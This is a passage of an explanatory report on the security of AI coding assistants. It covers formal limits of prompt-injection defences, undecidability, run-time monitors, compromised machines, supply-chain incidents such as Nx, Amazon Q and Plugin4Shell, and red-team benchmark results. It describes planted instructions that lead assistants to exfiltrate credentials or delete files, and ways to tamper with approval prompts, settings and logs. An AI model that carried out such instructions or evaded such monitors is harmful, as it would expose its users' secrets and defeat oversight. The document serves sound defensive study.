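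Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so the mathematics is very likely right. Its implications for real defences are less clear. The failure it guarantees lies exactly at the threshold, and they acknowledge that this failure is harmless if behaviour at that level is benign. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. A defence could leave prompts up to 0.49 unchanged and turn all higher ones into 0.49. It would be continuous and complete, and the only safe prompts it changed would be those between 0.49 and 0.5. In this example, giving up a tiny amount of usefulness removes the impossibility.

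The assumption of a connected space is also doubtful, because prompts are finite strings of tokens with nothing between one string and the next. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a counterexample with two separate prompts, one safe and one unsafe, where a defence that turns both into the safe one has all three properties. They point out that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. But a real defence never receives the points in between, and the prompt *z* may be one that nobody can type.

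They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete and utility-preserving defence must turn two different prompts into the same one. A sanitiser is meant to do this. If it deletes the planted line from a README, the result is identical to a README that never contained the line. The model can't distinguish the two cases, so any attack detection has to happen before the rewrite, but no harmful prompt needs to get through.

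Continuity fails just as easily. In another counterexample on the same line, the defence leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged and turns all the others into 0. This defence is complete and preserves every safe prompt, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. A blocklist is discontinuous in the same way.

Under a stronger theorem in the paper, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the harm score rises more steeply than the defence can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues tested this on scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, arranged on a grid with 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. In the main test, the defence left every prompt unchanged, so all 66 cells stayed unsafe. They then built a continuous defence that moved prompts almost sideways, with little reduction in harm. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did. However, a discontinuous defence that could move a prompt by up to eight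 grid steps left no unsafe cells. The tests are consistent with the theorem, but the number of cells that stayed unsafe depended heavily on the defence.

Bhatt and colleagues expressly exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, hard blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters, ensembles of defences, human review, systems with adaptive thresholds and systems that may reject or redirect a prompt. These exclusions cover nearly every layer in a coding assistant. In their introduction, however, they count classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the affected defences, which is hard to reconcile with this list. The trilemma constrains smooth rewriting of prompts, but it doesn't show that prompt injection defences in general must fail.

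### What a script's text can't settle

The results so far concern text entering or leaving a model. The stranger's test suite raises a different problem, because no checker can correctly determine for every script whether it will ever send the credential anywhere. This limits what a cautious harness might do, which is to have a checker read the test files first and approve them only if they will never send it.

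The proof starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding for any given program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. Now suppose that a perfect checker existed. Take any program *P* and write a script with two steps:

1. Run *P* in a simulation that has no access to real files or the network.
2. Send the credential to an outside address.

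The script sends the credential exactly if *P* stops. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether *P* stops, for any *P*, which is impossible.

Cohen (1984) reached the same kind of contradiction more directly in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. He imagined a procedure that could always tell from a program's text whether it was a virus, meaning a program that infects others. He then described a program that runs this procedure on itself and infects others only if the answer is "not a virus", so either answer is wrong. A test file could in principle run a perfect credential checker on itself in the same way and do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

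These arguments apply to more than viruses and credentials. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, had already proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In modern terms, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's results have a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not actions it takes along the way, such as sending a file. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem to such observable behaviour.

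*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the argument to a guardrail between an agent and a computer. No such guardrail can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and nothing else. A finite blacklist of individual programs will always miss some, because infinitely many programs share the behaviour. A pattern such as "anything that contains this word" covers infinitely many programs, but it still cannot block exactly those with the behaviour.

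A checker can avoid one kind of error completely if it is allowed enough of the other. To let no forbidden script through, for example, it might reject every script that isn't written in a very restricted language without network functions. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must exclude infinitely many permitted ones whenever the policy is undecidable. If it wrongly excluded only finitely many, a programmer could add those as exceptions and the guard would be perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. The theorem doesn't measure how much usefulness is lost, because the excluded outputs could be ones that nobody needs.

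In practice, undecidability is probably not the main obstacle. The halting problem concerns programs with unlimited time and memory, but a harness can stop a test suite after ten minutes. Many test files are also short enough for a competent reader to understand completely. Cohen noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, although a suitable virus can also get around any particular scheme. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends looking for methods that work well in practice.

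A more ordinary problem is that a script's behaviour often depends on things outside its text. The tests might load a package whose latest version appeared an hour ago, or download a data file and act on its contents. A checker could read every line of the test files and still be unable to determine what they would do.

### Blocking the action when it happens

A run-time monitor lets the script run and acts only when the script attempts something the rules forbid. In the two-step script above, if *P* never stops, the script never tries to send the credential. If *P* does stop, the script asks the operating system for a network connection, and the monitor refuses. The monitor only has to check whether this particular request is for a forbidden connection, which is much easier than predicting whether the script will ever make one.

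Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies such monitors can enforce. His monitors observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to violate the policy. They have no information about its future steps or about what it would have done in other runs. It follows that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run of the program on its own.
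2. Once it has rejected the beginning of a run, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is a single forbidden operation.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. A rule that everyone eventually gets access to a resource isn't a safety property. However long someone has waited, access could still come later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. A rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

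For the credential, the most important case is information flow, meaning what an observer can learn from a program's behaviour. Suppose the tests send the number 7. Whether this reveals anything about the credential depends on what they would have sent if the credential had been different. A monitor observes only the run that takes place, so it can't enforce the policy "reveal nothing about the credential" exactly.

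A monitor that cannot enforce a policy exactly can enforce a stricter policy that implies it. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all sending in the second. Applied to the credential file, the rule would stop a test that opened the file and then tried to contact an outside address. It would also stop a test that read the credential for a good reason and then downloaded a harmless package. Schneider points out that a stricter policy may forbid acceptable runs and, in the limiting case, forbids all of them, as a layer that denies everything does.

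If a coding assistant's model runs on a provider's servers, a ban on all sending after a file read would stop the assistant almost immediately. The rule would have to exempt the provider's address or apply only to the commands the assistant runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for a related rule, which permanently removes certain tools after the first read of untrusted content, but the proof's assumptions limit the attacks it covers.

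Some researchers have extended Schneider's result by proving that monitors which can insert or suppress actions, instead of only stopping the program, can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* also describes an extension by Ray to deterministic gates that check an agent's tool calls. Such a gate can enforce the safety properties whose violations it can recognise, provided it gets correct answers to certain outside questions, such as whether the employer has really approved an address. If the only evidence of approval is the README's own claim, the gate, like the model, can't tell whether the claim is true.

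Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce all of their policies, and that forbidding more runs never causes a violation of an enforceable policy. A developer can therefore add a network block to a set of file permissions without weakening either, although each addition may make the assistant less useful.

All of this holds only if the monitor sees every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the policy has to include them all. The operating system, not the harness, should therefore enforce any rule about the tests' network connections. Even then, a test could copy the credential into a project file that the developer later publishes, and a rule about connections during the test run wouldn't prevent that.

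Schneider, like Anderson, also assumes that the program can't interfere with the monitor. If the tests can change the monitor's stored state or its rules, they can make it approve anything. An operating system normally protects its own memory from the programs it runs, but the harness usually has no such protection from tests that run without a sandbox.

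## Why the assistant's rules cannot hold on a compromised machine

Suppose the developer runs the stranger's tests without a sandbox, and one of them compromises the machine by starting a program that stays in the background. Desktop operating systems grant most access by account, not by program, so the intruder's program has the same rights as the coding assistant, and the assistant's rules can't restrain it. This problem has little to do with language models, and software vendors have accepted the reasons for it for decades.

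### Going around the assistant, or changing it

The intruder's simplest attack is to ignore the assistant, open the credential file and send its contents out. Because this involves no tool call, the permission rules, the reviewing model and the approval prompt have nothing to check.

An intruder can gain more by changing the assistant itself, though this takes more work. The program files are often in the developer's home directory, where any program running under the account can replace them. The settings are usually there too, so the intruder can add an allow rule or delete a deny rule. An altered harness could show a harmless command in the approval window and run a different one. It could also leave its own actions out of the log, so a clean log from a compromised machine is weak evidence that nothing happened.

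Anderson's reference monitor has to resist tampering, so an obvious step is to move the rules out of the account's reach. In Claude Code, an administrator can store "managed settings" where ordinary accounts can't write, and according to *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security firm Adversa AI, these settings outrank all others. That protects the file, but the program that reads it still runs under the developer's account. The intruder could start an altered copy of the assistant that skips the managed file, or change the account's search path so that typing the assistant's name starts the copy. On Windows, the intruder may not need a copy. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, by Microsoft's Edge team, explains that programs a user starts can normally load code into each other while they run. Some Linux distributions restrict such loading, but they don't stop the intruder from replacing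 files that the account owns.

Encrypting the credential gives only limited protection, because the account must be able to decrypt it for normal use. Edge encrypts saved passwords with a key that Windows protects, but its developers describe this as mainly a deterrent, since an intruder can collect the passwords from the browser's memory. An assistant that checked its own files for changes would have a similar weakness, because the intruder could remove the check. Sending the log to another machine helps somewhat, because the intruder can't erase entries already sent, although it can falsify later ones.

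### Older statements of the same limit

Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains why the project behind Google's browser doesn't count local attacks as security bugs. Anyone who can run software with the user's rights can replace program files, change the configuration and read all the user's data, and "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense". The FAQ applies the same reasoning to malware that a remote attacker controls. It also says that company policies set in Chrome generally aren't a security boundary against the local user, except on ChromeOS, where the browser is integrated more deeply with the operating system. An assistant's managed settings on an ordinary laptop seem to have much the same limitation.

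In a threat model of this kind, a vendor decides which bugs to treat as its responsibility, and it benefits from keeping the list short. But readers don't have to trust the vendor's reasons in this case, because anyone can check that a program can read the files of the account it runs under.

In 2000, Microsoft published a broader version in its *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, which eWeek credits to Scott Culp. Under the first law, if an attacker persuades you to run his program, "it's not your computer anymore". Microsoft added that no software vendor could fix such problems, because they follow from the way computers work. *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)* softened the law to "not solely your computer anymore".

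The original wording suited Windows at the time. Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* recalls that any program on Windows 98 had full control of the computer. Windows NT 4.0 could separate ordinary users from the administrator, but people who worked as administrator lost that protection. With that separation, a program that runs as an ordinary user can't simply rewrite the operating system. This is an improvement, but it does little to protect the developer in the example, whose credential, source code and assistant all belong to the ordinary account.

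Taken literally, the law is also too broad, because people run strangers' code in their browsers all day. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* considers an attacker who already runs native code in the sandboxed process that draws web pages. The project takes responsibility for protecting users from that attacker, but not from hostile code outside the sandbox. Whether a rule can hold therefore depends on which side of an enforced boundary the attacker's code is on.

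Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deeper version in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns readable source code into the program that a computer runs. Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a secret entrance whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords at login. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Every later compiler built with the altered one would still add the secret entrance, although its source code was clean.

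For a coding assistant, this means that reading the harness's source code doesn't establish what the installed program does. Thompson noted that an attacker could use the same method in other tools that handle programs, or even in the processor's microcode. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for compilers, which rebuilds the compiler using a second, independent compiler and compares the results bit by bit. The test relies on the assumption that the same attacker hasn't altered both compilers, so it makes the trusted computing base more robust but doesn't remove it.

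### When the attacker's code comes with an update

The intruder in the example arrived with a project from a stranger. Developers also install packages and extensions from suppliers they have good reason to trust, and in 2025 attackers targeted users of coding assistants through two such suppliers.

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. They had used a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows to obtain the publishing token. When a developer installed the package, a script collected credentials and uploaded them to a public repository under the developer's own GitHub account. The script also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to search for sensitive files.

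The assistant gave the attackers a flexible search tool they didn't have to write, but no new access, because the script could already open every file the assistant could. If the model had refused the request, that part of the search would have failed, but the rest of the script would still have run. The registry removed the altered versions within hours, and the maintainers revoked their tokens and moved to a publishing method that doesn't rely on long-lived tokens. These steps couldn't recover what the script had already taken, and attackers went on to use stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public.

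A month earlier, an attacker had used a token with excessive rights in Amazon's build process to add code to the official Amazon Q extension for the editor VS Code, and Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0. The code contained a prompt with instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the code from running. Amazon revoked the credentials, withdrew the version and released a clean one.

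Here the assistant itself would have carried out the deletions. The prompt's content was typical of prompt injection, but it came from the vendor's own software, so training a model to distrust files and web pages would not have taught it to distrust this text. A reviewing model might have refused the deletions, but whoever can change the extension can probably also switch off the reviewer. A mistake by the attacker, rather than any layer of defence, prevented the damage.

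Assistants install plugins from online marketplaces. As a safeguard, a careful marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and "pins" it by recording its hash, a long identifier for that exact version of the code. *Plugin4Shell*, which the security firm AIR published in September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the assistant would still report a correct installation. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so when the marketplace moved the pin to a newer version, the swapped code could reach existing users without any action from them.

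In this case, the assistant added an automatic delivery channel and its user's full rights, but the model's judgement played no part in the flaw. Red Hat (2026) describes how Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox, and how a single consent to install covers every script and helper program the plugin later calls.

The missing check takes one line, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on AIR's findings. After fetching the code, the assistant has to compare the code's actual version with the pinned one and stop if they differ. Anthropic added the check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reported on 18 September that Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot and that Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. GitHub replied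 that its own site blocks the misleading names that the attack on Copilot needs. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

AIR, which calls the attack chain "proven end to end", built working demonstrations against all four assistants and showed in separate research that people can take over the repositories behind add-ons already in use. However, it reports no real attack that combined the two. AIR also sells its own marketplace, which it describes as unaffected. The flaw itself is well supported, since two vendors changed their products in response.

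### What the folder-trust question decides

TrustFall shows that a stranger's program can also start when a developer opens a project and agrees to trust it. Coding assistants can use helper programs, for example to query a database, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A project can list its helpers in one configuration file and, in Claude Code, approve them in advance in another. When the developer opens the folder, the assistant asks whether to trust it. If the developer says yes, the harness starts the helpers as ordinary programs with the developer's rights.

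All this happens before the model has received any of the project. Training against prompt injection can't help, nor can a classifier on tool results or a rule about tool calls, because there have been no tool calls yet. The helper could read the credential and send it out while the developer was still typing the request to fix the test.

Adversa AI found the same behaviour in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, "trust" was the preselected answer, so pressing Enter accepted it. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the helpers by name, and Cursor CLI's gave a general warning about MCP. Copilot CLI's prompt didn't mention helpers, and neither did the one in Claude Code 2.1.129, the version Adversa AI tested. Claude Code asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version warned that the configuration could run code and offered to open the folder with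 the helpers disabled.

Anthropic declined the report. Under its threat model, a developer who answers yes to the trust question consents to the project's whole configuration, so anything that starts afterwards has permission. Consistent with this, in October 2025 Anthropic fixed a bug that did break the boundary by letting helpers start before the question appeared. In early 2026 it also stopped projects from redirecting the assistant's traffic to another server and from skipping the trust question through their settings. Adversa AI doesn't dispute where the boundary lies, but objects that the question doesn't tell developers what they are agreeing to. It also objects that Claude Code shows a red warning when a project tries to switch off permission prompts but none when a project approves its own helpers. Anthropic replies that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the red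 warning is an additional layer of defence.

Blocking the helpers alone would not make the example safe, because a developer who goes on to run a stranger's tests without a sandbox accepts the same risk anyway. But many people open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is any good, perhaps with the assistant's help, and they must answer the "trust this folder" question before they can do so. Agreeing in effect lets a program they haven't seen run with all their permissions, and most people would probably take the question to mean something milder.

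Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that Claude Code shows no dialog when it runs on a build server through Anthropic's official GitHub integration. An outsider could therefore include a helper in a proposed change to a project. The helper starts as soon as the server runs the assistant on that proposal, and it can reach any credentials stored on the server. Adversa AI demonstrated this on its own repository and advises against running the assistant on proposals that nobody has reviewed.

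Managed settings are useful against TrustFall, even though they fail against an intruder who is already on the machine. If they turn off automatic approval of project helpers, a downloaded project can't turn it back on, because none of its code is running yet. Adversa AI's chief technology officer told Help Net Security that he had rarely seen companies use them this way.

### How each problem leads to the other

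An injected instruction usually loses its influence when the session ends, unless it gets the assistant to save something that a later session reads. Researchers at Novee Security showed this with a pair of Codex agents that sorted GitHub issues. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, an attacker could make one run leave a file that steered the next agent. The file was AGENTS.md, which Codex treats as project instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI tightened its workflows and now documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input.

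The lasting change can also be a program. An injected command might add a line to the file the developer's shell runs every time it starts, or a project might lead the assistant to write outside the project's folder, as in the GhostApproval flaws that ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes. The attacker then no longer needs the model. This is a good reason for Codex's sandbox to keep its own settings read-only.

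Local code can also plant text or settings for the assistant to pick up later. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that malware of the Shai-Hulud family, a group of self-spreading worms, has added commands to Claude Code's settings that run whenever a session begins. Removing the infected package doesn't remove these commands, because they are stored elsewhere. An intruder could also add a sentence to an instruction file or to the assistant's saved memory. If the developer then committed the instruction file, colleagues would receive the sentence on machines that the intruder had never touched.

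Trent also summarises a case from the security firm Mandiant in which the two problems alternated. An attacker took over an active assistant session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. Once someone installed it, the package stole access tokens, and the attacker used a worm to spread through about 100 internal repositories. Trent's account is second-hand and doesn't explain how the attacker got into the session, so it is hard to say which rule, if any, would have prevented the takeover.

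Whoever cleans up such a machine should therefore not only remove the malicious package but also compare the assistant's settings, instruction files and memory with copies from before the attack, and replace every credential the account could access. Asking the assistant on that machine whether everything looks normal is a poor test, because it may be using the altered files.

### Where the boundary can go

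The remedy is to put an enforced boundary between the stranger's code and whatever needs protection. Developers can choose from several such boundaries. With the first four in the table, the assistant and the project run inside the boundary and the credential stays outside.

| Boundary | Attacker it excludes | Attacker it doesn't exclude | What the developer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Code under the second account that tries to open the developer's private files | Code that exploits the kernel or a program with higher rights | The kernel, the file permissions and all programs with higher rights |
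| Container (an isolated environment that shares the machine's kernel) | Code limited to the files and connections the container received | Code that exploits the shared kernel | The kernel, the container software and the list of shared folders |
| Virtual machine | Code that controls a whole operating system inside it | Code that exploits the virtualisation software | The virtualisation software, the host system and the shared folders |
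| Remote workspace | Code in the workspace that looks for files on the laptop | Code that wants the workspace's own source code and tokens | The provider and the software that connects the laptop |
| Hardware-held key | A thief who wants to copy the key and use it later | Code that requests signatures while the key is connected | The device and whatever shows the user what they are approving |

A virtual machine is usually the stronger choice for a project from a stranger, since an intruder who breaks its kernel still has to break the virtualisation software. A container is lighter, but an intruder can escape it through a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host. A shortcut taken for convenience may matter more than the choice between the two. If the developer shares the whole home directory with the container so that the assistant can find its settings, the tests can read the credential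 without exploiting any flaw.

Remote workspaces have a related problem, because they need some access of their own to be useful. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Orca demonstrated an attack in which text in a GitHub issue steered a Copilot agent inside a Codespace, GitHub's remote workspace. The attack obtained the workspace's access token, and with it control of the repository, without involving the developer's laptop. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

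Unlike the other boundaries, a hardware-held key keeps the secret inside a chip, which signs requests on the computer's behalf. Malware can't copy the secret, but it can send the chip requests to sign. Some devices require a touch for each signature, which limits how many requests malware can get signed but doesn't show the person what they are approving. Many cloud services use the key only at login and then issue a temporary token. If that token is stored in an ordinary file, the intruder can steal it and use it until it expires.

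All of these boundaries protect in only one direction. A virtual machine protects the laptop from the project, but an intruder who controls the laptop also controls the virtual machine and can use the developer's login to enter a remote workspace. Once the laptop is compromised, only rules enforced by another machine still hold. For example, a server can reject any change to the main branch until a second person approves it from a different computer.

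The developer also wants to copy the repaired code from inside the boundary. If the stranger's tests altered the project while they ran, and the developer copies the result to the laptop and runs it, the attacker's code runs on the laptop too. Copying out only the few changed lines, after reading them, avoids most of this risk. Limiting network access and the credentials inside the boundary reduces the remaining damage.

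## What controlled attack tests found

Developers need to know how often a model follows a planted instruction unless they keep the credential outside an enforced boundary, and they can learn this only from experiments. Published attack success rates range from 0% to almost 100%. Assistants do differ that much in some cases, but much of the spread comes from differences between the tests.

### How an attack test works

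Researchers could turn the running example into a test by copying the project, planting the line in its README, putting a fake credential on an isolated machine and asking an assistant to fix the failing test. If the fake credential reaches a server they control, the attack has succeeded. They would repeat this with other projects and other planted lines and report the share of successes. That share depends on several choices:

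| Choice | In the running example | How it affects the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, model and version | Claude Code or Codex with a named model | A new model or a changed default can make the figure obsolete |
| Settings | No sandbox, no approval prompts | A sandbox can stop an attack that the model went along with |
| Task | Fix a failing test | The task determines which files the assistant opens and runs |
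| Attacker's goal | Send the credential out | A model can recognise a conspicuous goal more easily |
| Place of the planted text | The README | The assistant may load an instruction file automatically but never open the README |
| Attempts per case | One wording, or fifty | Each further attempt gives the attacker another chance |
| Success criterion | The credential arrives at the server | A test that counts proposed commands will report more successes |

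Researchers also need to measure ordinary usefulness, preferably on the same tasks, because an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Real models sometimes come close to this. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes refusals that stopped both the attack and the legitimate task.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, reports attack success and usefulness for two coding assistants. Injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Codex scored 70.0% for usefulness and Claude Code only 36.7%, so Claude Code may have been safer partly because it got less done. If each attack success rate comes from 30 cases, the number the benchmark has for other types of attack, the difference is only two successful attacks.

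### Tests on coding assistants

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large test of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers planted instructions in rule files of the kind developers download to guide an assistant's coding style, then gave the assistants ordinary programming tasks. Each of the 314 planted instructions called for a command from a public collection that security teams use to check their detection software. The researchers removed openly hostile words, presented each command as a routine first step, and let the assistants run commands without asking for approval. An attack counted as successful if the assistant ran commands that matched the attacker's. Between 41% and 84% of attacks succeeded, depending on the set-up.

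Liu and colleagues tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102 with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vendors have since replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date. The 84% figure also includes commands that only listed information about the machine, so it is not a rate of theft.

Another of their findings is less out of date. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, a follow-up article by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports that disabling direct terminal access didn't fully solve the problem. The assistant could still write the attacker's commands into a source file, which the developer would later run during normal work. A better model should do this less often, but a rule that covers only the terminal can't prevent it.

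Liu and colleagues also report that when the planted text asked one assistant to find cloud credentials, it first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because the full search was slow. An attacker who relies on an assistant therefore doesn't need to know how the victim's machine is organised, knowledge that an ordinary malicious script often requires.

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) assumed that the user had already connected the assistant to a malicious tool. They tailored their attacks to six products, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot, and got their own commands to run on every pairing of assistant and model they tried. This proves that none of those pairings reliably withstood a malicious tool, but it is weaker evidence about a malicious README, whose author controls much less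 of what the model reads.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, studied how seven products handle hostile tools and found large differences. They rated the risk as low to medium for Claude Code, medium for Gemini CLI, medium to high for Cursor and high for Cline. They based these ratings on published reports and product features as well as experiments, so the ratings are not attack success rates. The ratings can also go out of date without any change to the model. For example, Claude Code did well partly because the user stayed involved, which is less true now that auto mode is the default.

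Of the 2026 tests, the one by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Payload* is probably the most informative for the running example. They took 20 real repositories in four programming languages and planted code that sent a secret to a server. In the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.4 worked on these repositories in 1,920 runs, which differed in the task, the wording of the request and any extra instructions from the user. An attack counted as successful if the server received the secret. A language model also judged whether the assistant had warned the user.

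| What the user asked for | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

With the same assistant, model and repositories, the rate for running tests was about five times the rate for fixing bugs. Zhu and colleagues explain that an assistant fixing a bug reads and edits selected files and is less likely to execute the poisoned one. When asked to run the tests, it treats the test files as tools for the task and seldom warns about them. Running the tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the assistant OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The running example combines bug fixing with running tests, so neither rate fits it exactly.

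The experiment measures the second route to the credential, through the tests themselves. Its results are not prompt injection rates in the strict sense, because the attackers planted code. An assistant that runs a poisoned test suite on request is doing what the user asked, so even a model that never mistook data for instructions could leak the credential unless it noticed the hostile code in the test files. The results also apply only to an assistant whose commands can reach a server. Without network access, the same runs would have leaked nothing to the server.

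The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The odds of a successful attack were about 29% lower with very short, vague requests than with the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. In one place they suggest that the assistant stops earlier and so executes less, and in another that it explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poisoned files. Until someone finds out which is right, the result is a poor reason to write vague requests.

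### Written security rules

In a third of their runs, Zhu and colleagues gave the assistant written security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. The assistant then warned the user more often, but the attacks didn't clearly become less successful. The warning often came after the planted code had run.

More specific rules may do better. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rules from known attacks and recorded failures, and placed them in the system prompt before each session. They tested six models on RedCode, a collection of harmful tasks for coding agents. Without a defence, the agents carried out 67.4% of the harmful actions. With one general set of rules, they carried out 43.6%, about a third fewer. With Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, they carried out 42.7%.

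Rules aimed at a single type of attack reduced the rate to 14.5%, but to use them an operator has to know in advance which type to expect. The general rules had to cover every type in the same amount of text, so they were less detailed. Wu and colleagues recovered 59% of the difference by combining passages from the specific rules without exceeding the original length. The effect of written rules therefore depends a good deal on what they say, and a test that uses only a vague reminder to be careful may understate what such rules can do.

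Still, 43.6% is a high rate for a layer that is supposed to protect a credential, and it may not apply to the README. RedCode doesn't distinguish between a harmful request from the user and a harmful instruction in a file, and Wu and colleagues make no separate claim about instructions in files. They also tested only fixed rewordings of the attacks, and even one of those, which asked the model to play a role, weakened the protection against harmful actions. The agents refused an average of only 0.14% of 731 ordinary task descriptions on safety grounds, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents completed ordinary tasks as well as before.

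### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set consists of texts written earlier, often against a different model. It is easy to reuse and lets researchers compare two versions of an assistant. But an attacker whose text fails can write another, and a defence may have learned to recognise the old texts without getting better at resisting new ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed texts, tried them against the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to produce better texts. For each defence, the team chose the version of the loop that seemed most likely to work.

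| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Additional training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
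| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the same benchmark, and Meta-SecAlign had let through 2%. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the table doesn't rank the defences. For example, PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it a better choice than a defence with 96% on a different test.

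People were better than automated search at defeating the prompt injection defences. In an online competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A single participant might have failed at most of them, but an attacker who publishes a README needs only one text that works, and can copy it from whoever found it.

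The automated attackers had advantages that the README's author may lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power and, when the target was a detector, access to its confidence score. A vendor can hide that score, but it can't easily stop an attacker from installing the same assistant, with the same default settings as the victim, and testing texts until one works. Real attacks are probably somewhere between the fixed set and the automated attacks in strength, and closer to the automated ones if the target is valuable.

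Nasr and colleagues still expect detectors to block unsophisticated attacks, which may well be most attacks. They also point out that in image recognition, training against attacks helped when new attacks were generated during training, and failed when the attacks were fixed in advance. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training is closer to the first approach because its attacks are constantly revised, which may help explain why it still had some effect against adaptive human attackers.

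One successful attack proves that a defence can fail under the conditions of the test. Many attempts give a success rate for attackers like those in the test. But a test with no successes doesn't prove that no successful attack exists, because nobody can try every text. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most an evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*" The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence.

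### An attacker that revises its emails

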